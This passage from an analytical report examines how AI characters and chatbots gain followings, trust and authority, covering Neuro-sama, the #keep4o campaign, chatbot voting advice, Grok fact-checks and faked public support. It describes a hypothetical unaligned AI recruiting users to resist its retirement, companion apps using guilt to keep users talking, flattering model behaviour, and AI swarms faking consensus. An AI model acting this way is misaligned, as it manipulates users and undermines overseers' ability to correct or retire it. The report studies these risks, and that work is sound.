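Lil Miquela is a computer-generated 19-year-old whom Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou created in 2016, and people write everything she posts. Durante (2026) notes in *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* that the character has advertised major brands and supported Black Lives Matter. According to Digiday, the account had nearly 2.5 million Instagram followers but had lost 141,837 in a year, and its followers reacted to posts much less than most human influencers' followers did.

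A character with a large following can also earn surprisingly little. Kapwing's *Virtual Influencers* estimates that Lil Miquela made $73,920 from sponsored posts in 12 months. Lu, the animated mascot of the Brazilian retailer Magalu, made about $2.5 million from 74 posts, with a team of artists, programmers and marketers working on her.

Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, gave a language model called Truth Terminal an account on X in 2024. The model wrote the drafts, and Ayrey could choose which to publish. He also controlled the bot's money. The account gained more than 200,000 followers, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, somebody created a cryptocurrency token based on a joke religion the bot had been posting about, and the bot promoted the token. Its total value passed $1 billion within weeks, then fell by more than 90%. Many of the buyers were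 probably speculators who cared little about the bot.

Neuro-sama is an AI VTuber, a livestreamer that appears as an animated character, and it has devoted fans. A language model generates its speech as viewers send messages. Tubefilter's *It’s happening* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 Neuro-sama's channel had over 160,000 paid subscriptions, the most on the streaming site Twitch. Jynxzi, the human streamer it overtook, had about 74,000.

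But viewers can buy subscriptions for one another, and about 158,000 of Neuro-sama's were gifts, according to Spilled.gg's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel*. Five days earlier the channel had about 7,500 subscriptions. The record therefore shows that some fans would spend a lot, but it is weak evidence of how many fans there were. Horetski's (2026) *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* reports that Jynxzi was back in first place by 26 January with 81,676 subscriptions, so Neuro-sama's total had fallen by about half or more. Such bursts are still lucrative. Tubefilter's *Meet the AI VTuber who just set a Twitch world record* estimates that a smaller one in January 2025 earned over $200,000 in a few hours.

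The money goes to Neuro-sama's developer, a British programmer known as Vedal, who builds its abilities, sets its filters and often appears beside it. In January 2023 Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks, apparently because Neuro-sama had denied the Holocaust, and Vedal tightened the filters. Vedal was absent during the January 2026 record, but a human streamer, Camila, had encouraged the gifts by promising to commission a new avatar.

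Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI give each user a private character. The company sets the rules, the user often chooses the personality, and nobody checks each reply before the user sees it. By July 2025, the research firm Appfigures had counted 220 million downloads of such apps and about $221 million in spending, or roughly $1 per download.

### Use and loyalty

That average suggests most people who try a companion never pay for it. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The survey defined companions broadly, and regular use alone does not show that a teenager would spend money on a character or defend it.

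The fans in Ye, Chen and colleagues' *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) were far more committed. Of 334 Neuro-sama viewers surveyed, 98% said the streams comforted them and 42% had paid money. Most of those who paid wanted to express affection for the character (81%) and support for Vedal (77%). But Ye and colleagues recruited largely through fan groups and offered Neuro-sama plush toys as prizes, so casual viewers are probably missing. In the logs of eight ordinary streams, only 1.59% of the people who chatted paid to highlight a message, though this was more than the 1.18% and 0.83% on two similar channels with human streamers.

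Neuro-sama's fans asked a question or tried to steer the show in about 85% of their paid messages, while more than half of the paid messages to the human streamers were reactions to something already said. Fans who pay to change what Neuro-sama does next may be buying entertainment rather than showing loyalty.

Trials of AI companions have mostly measured how users feel. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that a short chat with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as a chat with a person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but let people choose how long to spend chatting,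 so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of users defending an AI began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, and some users had relied on it for work and others for company. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning," and compared the model to a friend.

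OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but many of the others couldn't choose it because they didn't pay. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason to keep the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional connection, 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement (a post could give two reasons). In a smaller set of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in about 27%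 and of practical dependence in 13%. Attachment was a large part of the protest, but some users had lost a tool they needed and would have complained even if they had felt no fondness for it.

There were few protesters. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.1% would be up to 800,000 people, and the accounts Wu found would be less than 1% of that number. Each account posted about ten times on average.

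They won a delay of about six months. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. An AI's supporters may therefore influence its successors even if they fail to save it.

Some have kept campaigning. In October 2026 one person proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The campaigner argued that this would free OpenAI from having to run the model. But anyone with suitable hardware could then run it, and no company could retire it again. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

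Later retirements have brought similar complaints. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users mourning that model in November. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) opposes the removal of ChatGPT's older voices on 11 December, mainly on practical grounds.

### From a following to power

AI characters have already brought in money, and their supporters have worked unpaid to pressure a company. This pressure matters for safety because retiring a model is one of the main ways to correct it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The model does not have to plan this, since a company that trains models to please people may produce devoted defenders by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made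 GPT-4o too flattering.

There is no good evidence yet that attachment to an AI character has changed many votes. Lil Miquela's owners have posted in support of political causes, but followers who agree with those posts may have agreed already. Companions could have more effect because they talk to each user privately and often. If five million voters used the same companion and it changed the vote of one in 100, it would change 50,000 votes. At the earlier estimate of $200 per vote in a US Senate race, changing that many through television advertising would cost $10 million.

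Fans do not necessarily accept whatever an operator does with a character. Ye and colleagues found that Neuro-sama's fans valued a consistent personality. If the character suddenly endorsed a political party, many of them might leave. Replika's owner removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, then restored it for existing users after an outcry.

Everyone who watches the AI streamer Neuro-sama hears the same words, but a private AI companion could present itself as a socialist to one user and a conservative to another, and ask both to oppose the same law. Cosimo de' Medici did something similar with his rival supporters. An unaligned AI could do it across millions of conversations, and users would notice only if they compared their conversations.

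Money helps to build a following but does not guarantee one. Lil Miquela is losing followers despite having had professional owners and famous sponsors, while one programmer built Neuro-sama's following over several years. Of the fans surveyed, 96% had discovered Neuro-sama through a platform's recommendations, so a platform could still stop it from reaching new fans.

### Whether an honest AI could win the same loyalty

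People can become attached to a character that is openly an AI. In the survey of Neuro-sama's fans, 72% called it a technical project, and 70% called it a virtual friend. Some liked it more because it was an AI, with no human performer who might break character. The people who defended GPT-4o also knew it was an AI.

But experiments suggest that an AI label can weaken a new bond. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people read sympathetic replies written by AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. In an earlier experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), however, 98 people talked about their feelings with a partner described as either a chatbot or a person, and both groups benefited about equally. A person wrote all the replies,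 and a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

These encounters were short, and a label may matter less after a year of daily conversation. An honest AI would probably win people over more slowly at first, but it could still end up with loyal users.

An AI character may lose more of its appeal by being honest about its feelings than by being honest that it is an AI. One fan told Ye and colleagues that the bond with Neuro-sama began with streams in which it argued that its emotions were real. An honest AI could play a character who says such things if everyone understood it as fiction, but it could not sincerely tell a lonely user that it had missed him all day unless it had good reason to believe this was true.

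Caring about users rules out manipulating them to hold their attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps and found that companions answered around two in five with guilt, a teasing hint or another trick to keep the user talking. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led to up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tricks made them more inclined to leave the app for good. An AI that lets users leave when they want to may therefore lose less engagement in the long run than it does in the short run.

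OpenAI's experience also suggests that a company can discourage unhealthy emotional reliance on its AI and still keep most of its users. It presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage such reliance, and lost the goodwill of some devoted users, but the great majority of users moved to the newer models. A company whose customers came mainly for companionship would risk much more.

The handicap is largest when an AI's own future is at stake. An AI that accepts oversight would not ask its users to fight its retirement, though it could not stop them. An unaligned AI could privately ask each of its users for help. If it had 800,000 daily users and 5% agreed, it would have 40,000 campaigners, more than six times the number of accounts that posted in support of GPT-4o.

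## How authority over knowledge and taste moves to AI

People can accept an AI's answers without liking it, much as they accept a calculator's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes this kind of authority, called epistemic authority, from expertise. An expert has to know more about a subject than most people do, while an epistemic authority only has to know more than the person asking. A second-year law student is not an expert, for example, but she may be her family's authority on parking fines. Some philosophers require only that people think the source knows more. This looser definition is the one that matters for influence, because patients who trust a quack follow his advice just as they would a good doctor's.

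A woman who asks a chatbot about a rash is only using it. If it suggests eczema and she thinks that is probably right, she also believes it. If her doctor then diagnoses psoriasis and she treats herself for eczema anyway, she prefers the chatbot's judgment to a human expert's, and the doctor has lost some authority to it.

### What surveys and experiments measure

Surveys about AI mostly measure use. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, and that nearly everyone who uses them for health finds the information helpful. But people who find the information helpful can still see a doctor, so these figures don't show that chatbots have replaced doctors' authority.

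In August 2025, 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, but fewer than 1% preferred them to other news sources, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. In a poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% said they turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, while 36% said they turned first to their preferred news organisation. One likely reason news differs from health is that people can read a newspaper online at any time but often can't see a doctor when they want to.

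People who use chatbots trust them more. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Information Environment on the Eve of the 2026 Quebec Election* reports that 57% of Quebecers who had used chatbots for political information were fairly or very confident in their accuracy, compared with 15% of those who hadn't. Using chatbots may build trust in them, or people who already trust them may be more likely to try them.

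Experiments before 2025 mostly tested formulas rather than chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a formula make forecasting errors often chose a human forecaster, even if they had seen the human do worse. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people who had not seen such errors gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

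A chatbot can also give reasons and answer objections. In an experiment with 572 participants, Maier, Wong and colleagues (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026) tested whether this changes what people do. Some participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after discussing it with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody. They trusted the AI much more than the human advisers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI adviser was rated more trustworthy than about 82% of the human ones. Yet people gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

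The AI may have changed so little because it mostly went along with people. It affirmed what they were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The human advisers were members of the public, and more than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. The experiment is still good evidence that people can trust an adviser without following its advice, but it doesn't show that they would rank a chatbot above their own doctor.

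Doctors sometimes give AI too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors can also give AI too much weight. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave AI recommendations to two groups of doctors trained in using AI, and planted errors in half of one group's recommendations. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors.

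### From a good record to blind trust

A new user can check many of an AI's answers herself. The recipe works, the train leaves when the AI said it would, and the spreadsheet adds up. After a few months she stops checking, as the welfare office did once its AI was rarely wrong. Then she asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and she can't tell if the answer is wrong.

Her experience may mislead her. Suppose 95% of her questions are easy, and the AI answers 99% of those correctly but only 60% of the hard ones. It is right 97% of the time overall, so she may expect the same accuracy on the hard questions, where she most needs help. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which found that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

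She may also let an AI choose her other advisers. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms, but usually picked an algorithm over an equally accurate human when they had to choose. Most seemed prone to pick the algorithm even when the human was more accurate. If she asked such a model whether to see a specialist or use a diagnostic program, it might well recommend the program.

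Still, deference often makes sense, as when people accept a calculator's long division without redoing it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that deference is legitimate when the user understands well enough what the tool can and cannot do. Its example is a researcher who has an AI summarise articles she has selected. She can open an article if its summary looks odd. The woman with the two medicines has no such check, so she needs evidence that the AI is accurate about drug interactions specifically, and that it flags questions it can't answer reliably.

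### Proofs and guesses

In mathematics, checking can replace trust almost completely. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that solved the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on the standard infinite-dimensional space (a separable Hilbert space). Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude built one that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, proof-checking software accepted a formal version. A mathematician can accept the result without trusting Claude, as long as she trusts the software and checks that the formal statement expresses the original problem correctly.

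Yet leading models often guess at facts they don't know, so an AI that solves famous problems can still be a poor source for a footballer's date of birth. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, one that guesses on 59% of the other 400 gives 236 wrong answers, which is 28% of all the answers it gives. One that guesses on 4% gives 16 wrong answers, or less than 3%.

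Voting involves both kinds of question. Some have a right answer that anyone can look up, such as whether a polling station closes at eight. In 2025 tests for States United's *AI and Elections*, ChatGPT made factual errors in 8.2% of its answers to voters' questions, and Google's AI in 6.9%. Follow-up tests in three states in 2026 found no errors, according to CyberScoop, although ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. This is progress, but three states are a small sample. Just before the November midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

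Which party to vote for depends on the voter's priorities as well as the facts. Suppose party A scores 9 out of 10 on security and 4 on the economy, and party B scores 5 and 9. If security gets 60% of the weight, A wins by 7.0 to 6.6. If the two issues count equally, B wins by 7.0 to 6.5. Two chatbots that agree on every fact can therefore recommend different parties if they weight the issues differently.

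### Asking a chatbot how to vote

*以色列大選前AI助選反添亂 聊天機器人投票建議現偏見* (葉, 2026) reports that before Israel's October 2026 election, testers gave four chatbots the same description of a voter who wanted tough security policies, free markets, separation of religion and state, and a broad government without extremists. Claude and ChatGPT ranked Gadi Eisenkot's party first, Gemini gave a rival list a 92% match, and Grok chose the Democrats. For a far-right voter, Claude at one point recommended a party that had already withdrawn.

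*Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that a quarter of Israelis said they were "considering or intending" to use chatbots to decide their vote, though some may never have done so. An official of Israel's elections committee called on technology companies not to recommend how people should vote, according to *ועדת הבחירות מזהירה* on the news site וואלה. Brazil's electoral court had already banned such advice in March, but chatbots were still giving it the next month, according to Black Belt News Network.

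Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) tested ChatGPT's and Gemini's voting advice in Hungary by giving them sets of beliefs that matched the positions of particular parties. Neither chatbot reliably identified the right party.

Ontario held municipal elections in the same month as Israel's vote. The Canadian Press' *Why some Ontario voters are turning to AI chatbots* (2026) describes Eric Apps, a Toronto lawyer whose ward had ten candidates, none of whom he knew well. He asked Claude for the five leading candidates and their policies on issues such as housing and bike lanes. The answer was clear and useful, but Claude found little about candidates who had received barely any news coverage. Apps treated the answer as a second opinion on a choice he had nearly made. There is no figure for how many Ontarians did the same.

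In Quebec, an estimated 40% of voters asked chatbots for election information that autumn, according to The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026). Most Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from reading their articles. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from a single hobby website that its owner had built with AI and that was full of errors. ChatGPT would also recommend a party one day and refuse to the next.

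Elsewhere, far fewer people consulted chatbots. In October 2026, 8% of American adults were using them for information about the midterms (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of those, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026), which comes to about 3% of all adults. Nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May (Erikson, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, 2026). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of American adults were uncomfortable with the idea.

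None of these surveys measured how many people followed the advice. If 3% of voters ask a chatbot for advice and one in ten of them switches sides as a result, 0.3% of votes change. If 40% ask and the same share switches, 4% of votes change. That would be enough to decide many elections if the chatbots all leaned the same way, but the four in the Israeli test did not.

### Grok as a referee

People on the social network X can call on the chatbot Grok during a public argument. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million requests for fact checks from Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

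Many of these users were not looking for a ruling. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 messages sent to Grok in spring 2025. Only 17.8% asked it to verify a claim, and another 12.5% were part of a debate, for example by asking who was right. More than three-quarters of users called on Grok just once, and its replies usually reached few people. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 47,899 requests for verification from early 2026, and about a quarter seemed rhetorical or contained no question.

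When Grok gave those users a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true, but this figure does not measure its accuracy. Only 30.4% of the answers named or linked to a source, so most users had to trust the verdict or look for evidence themselves.

Accuracy is hard to measure because human fact-checkers also disagree with one another. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of that research, with 100 posts, found a wider gap, with rates of 54.5% and 64.0%. By the later figures, Grok is about as good a fact-checker as a professional, but on many disputed posts no fact-checker could give a verdict that the others would accept.

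An AI that referees disputes also needs both sides to accept it. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that AI fact checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reaction depended on their party. Those who asked Grok for fact checks were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. If each side accepts only its own AI, neither AI can settle the argument.

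### Who decides what is good

Cultural authority is the power to decide what counts as good, important or prestigious. No later event can prove that a novel deserved its prize, so a jury's verdict can create part of the reputation it is supposed to recognise. In *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003), Ginsburgh and van Ours studied a piano competition in Brussels whose finalists play in random order. Those who happened to play later tended to rank higher, yet a higher rank led to more success afterwards.

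Critics have a similar power, and for little-known writers a critic's attention can matter more than the critic's opinion. Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, found that bad reviews in the *New York Times* reduced sales of books by established authors by about 15% but raised sales of books by unknown authors by about 45%.

Even an encyclopedia written by volunteers can influence experts. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson and colleagues prepared more than 150 articles on decisions of the Irish Supreme Court and published a random half on Wikipedia. Judges then cited those decisions over 20% more often. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of nearly 900,000 AI-written articles. Readers can suggest changes but cannot edit it themselves. If judges came to rely on it as they do on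 Wikipedia, one company would have influence that thousands of volunteers now share.

A recommendation can bring an audience without prestige. *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) estimated that a place on Spotify's biggest playlist added almost 20 million streams to a song, but such a place does not carry the prestige of a Pulitzer Prize. An AI assistant that suggests a novel and explains why it is a masterpiece both directs readers to the book, as a playlist directs listeners to a song, and judges its quality, as a critic does.

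The novelist Rie Qudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about 5% of her book came word for word from ChatGPT. This gave ChatGPT little authority, because the jury was still human. An AI would have much more authority if it chose which books the jury read. If a prize gets 3,000 entries and the judges have time for 100, an AI that picks those 100 rejects about 97% of the books before any judge opens them.

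### Who gains from the authority

When people trust an AI, whoever writes its instructions often gains influence over them. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI, the company that makes Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. For a few hours, one person with access had been able to use the trust that Grok had built with millions of users. Companies can use such trust openly when they decide whether their chatbots will recommend a political party.

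The owner of the Quebec hobby website also gained influence, apparently without meaning to. A rich campaign could build a hundred such sites on purpose, as companies already publish rankings to sway AI assistants. AI makers can buy authority more honestly by paying for news articles and accuracy tests, though the results still have to persuade users. An unaligned AI could use people's trust in it without anyone's permission.

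An honest AI can earn at least as much authority as a less honest rival when users can check answers, because the rival also has to be right. It may earn less when they can't. Maier and colleagues found that people rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. A voter who wants to be told which party to choose may prefer a chatbot that names one to a chatbot that explains how the answer depends on her priorities.

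A more hopeful view is that AI gives ordinary people advice that once required money or connections, and frees them from gatekeepers who were often wrong or self-interested. The evidence supports much of this. Apps learned about candidates he might otherwise have ignored. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, Grok gave about 30 answers for every correction displayed by Community Notes, X's system of volunteer fact checks. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that correct headline labels from AI fact-checkers helped both liberals and conservatives tell true news from false.

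The argument is most convincing for people who would otherwise have had no advice, and weaker if everyone ends up with the same adviser. Suppose 10,000 doctors have 1,500 patients each, and 1% of the doctors are wrong about the safe dose of a drug. That puts 150,000 people at risk. If a quarter of the 15 million patients ask one AI model instead and it makes the same mistake, 3.75 million are at risk. But the company that runs the model could correct the mistake in a day, while the 100 doctors may never be found.

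## Faked public support and what honest AI cannot copy

Obedience, votes, trust, attention and belief all have to come from real people, but a campaign can fake them by inventing people. Counterfeit legitimacy is apparent public support or consent produced by deception, and it is much older than AI. In 1848 the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all British men, brought Parliament a petition that they said had 5.7 million signatures. Clerks at the House of Commons counted 1,975,496, including forged signatures of Queen Victoria and the Duke of Wellington.

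### Why invented supporters are useful

People often judge what is normal or true by what others seem to think. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious. Three actors had nearly as much effect as a larger group. When one actor gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many mistakes.

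Opinions also persuade people more when they seem independent. Wilder's *Perception of Groups, Size of Opposition, and Social Influence* (1977) found that people yielded more to several separate groups than to the same number of people in a single group. A campaign would therefore want its invented supporters to seem unconnected.

Even one fake vote can affect a comment's final rating. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake upvote each, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. A single fake downvote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it.

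Officials treat comments, petitions and crowds as signs of consent because they often have nothing better, and information about public opinion can change what they do. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) gave a random half of New Mexico's state representatives the results of a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal. Those representatives then voted more in line with their constituents' wishes. But officials can't easily tell who is writing to them. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The legislators answered about 17% of the emails by people and 15% of those by GPT-3.

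### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Federal agencies must consider public comments when they write rules (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). The FCC received more than 22 million comments. Four years later, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

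The Republic's *NY AG* reports that over 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a $4.2 million campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group. That is about 49 cents each. In a statement quoted by WBFO (2021), James said that marketing companies had lured people to websites with free gifts, then used their identities and made up their responses. Her investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million comments against the repeal under invented names, at almost no cost.

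The fake comments probably did not change any commissioner's mind. FCC chairman Ajit Pai already wanted the repeal, and the commission approved it three to two, along party lines, in December 2017. The investigators concluded, in a report quoted by Common Dreams (2021), that many of the comments gave the decision "cover". Without them, opponents could have pointed to a one-sided public response. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) set aside form letters and duplicates and found that 99.7% of the remaining comments, about 800,000 in all, opposed the repeal.

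Officials who benefit from fake comments have little reason to look for them. In November 2017, James's predecessor, Eric Schneiderman, wrote publicly to Pai that he was investigating the fake comments and that the FCC had not given him the records he needed. The commissioners still voted three weeks later.

### AI accounts on Reddit

Comments sent to a government agency rarely get replies, but members of an online forum argue back. On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes an experiment there by researchers at the University of Zurich. For four months from November 2024, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from dozens of accounts without telling anyone. Some comments claimed to come from people with relevant experience, such as a rape victim or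 a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

No one in the forum flagged the accounts, according to Dataconomy, although Reddit said it had detected many of them itself. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments. The comparison is weak evidence of persuasive skill, because many ordinary comments are short or careless. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can pass for people on a forum where members read closely and reply.

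The researchers reviewed each comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. According to The Decoder, one account still argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them after collecting the data. Reddit then banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands, according to 404 Media. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning and that the team decided not to publish. An unaligned AI that did the same would have no reason to tell anyone, and no university could discipline it.

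### Influence operations and AI swarms

Most operations investigators have documented seem to have achieved little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work credited to the wrong people and an index of "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign appears to have reached fairly small audiences. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that a marketing company in the Philippines was using ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments praising the country's president. Its investigators said that AI had not generally increased engagement with such operations.

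Earlier research also found small effects. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the fake accounts that Russia ran on Twitter during the 2016 American election. In their sample, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the accounts. The study detected no relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

These results may be too reassuring, because they cover only operations that somebody caught. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so it has no record of an operator who runs an open model.

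In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect operations that fake public support to become much better. Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to spot because they repeatedly posted the same text. In a swarm, many AI-run characters work together, respond to the people they meet and keep their identities over time and across platforms. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst compare a swarm to a social organism and earlier networks to a megaphone.

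According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is that a swarm can create the illusion of wide agreement, which can shift norms as well as opinions. If Wilder was right about separate groups, agreeing posts from apparent strangers in a dozen communities should be more convincing than the same number of posts in one community.

The *Science* article is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured a swarm changing a country's opinion. The Zurich experiment supports the claim that AI characters can pass for people. It is less clear whether they could get enough attention, since swarms compete for people's limited time with all other AI content. Comments to a government agency avoid this problem, because the law requires officials to consider them.

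### What an honest AI may not do

The rules that AI companies publish for their models would forbid most of this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude not to tell even white lies and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. This is because people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AI tells them about itself and the world, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

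Claude's honesty rules apply to what it sincerely asserts. They allow it to write a persuasive essay or a villain's speech, so they would not by themselves stop it from drafting 10,000 letters for a customer to send under invented names. But Claude's constitution also requires it to weigh the harm that a customer's deception would do to others, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. The criteria for legitimacy include whether people gain power through a process widely seen as fair or through fraud and deception, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply to them, and whether they act openly.

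OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found these prohibitions unchanged in the October 2026 version. Under the new version, a model should also support human oversight and should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's honesty rule requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about.

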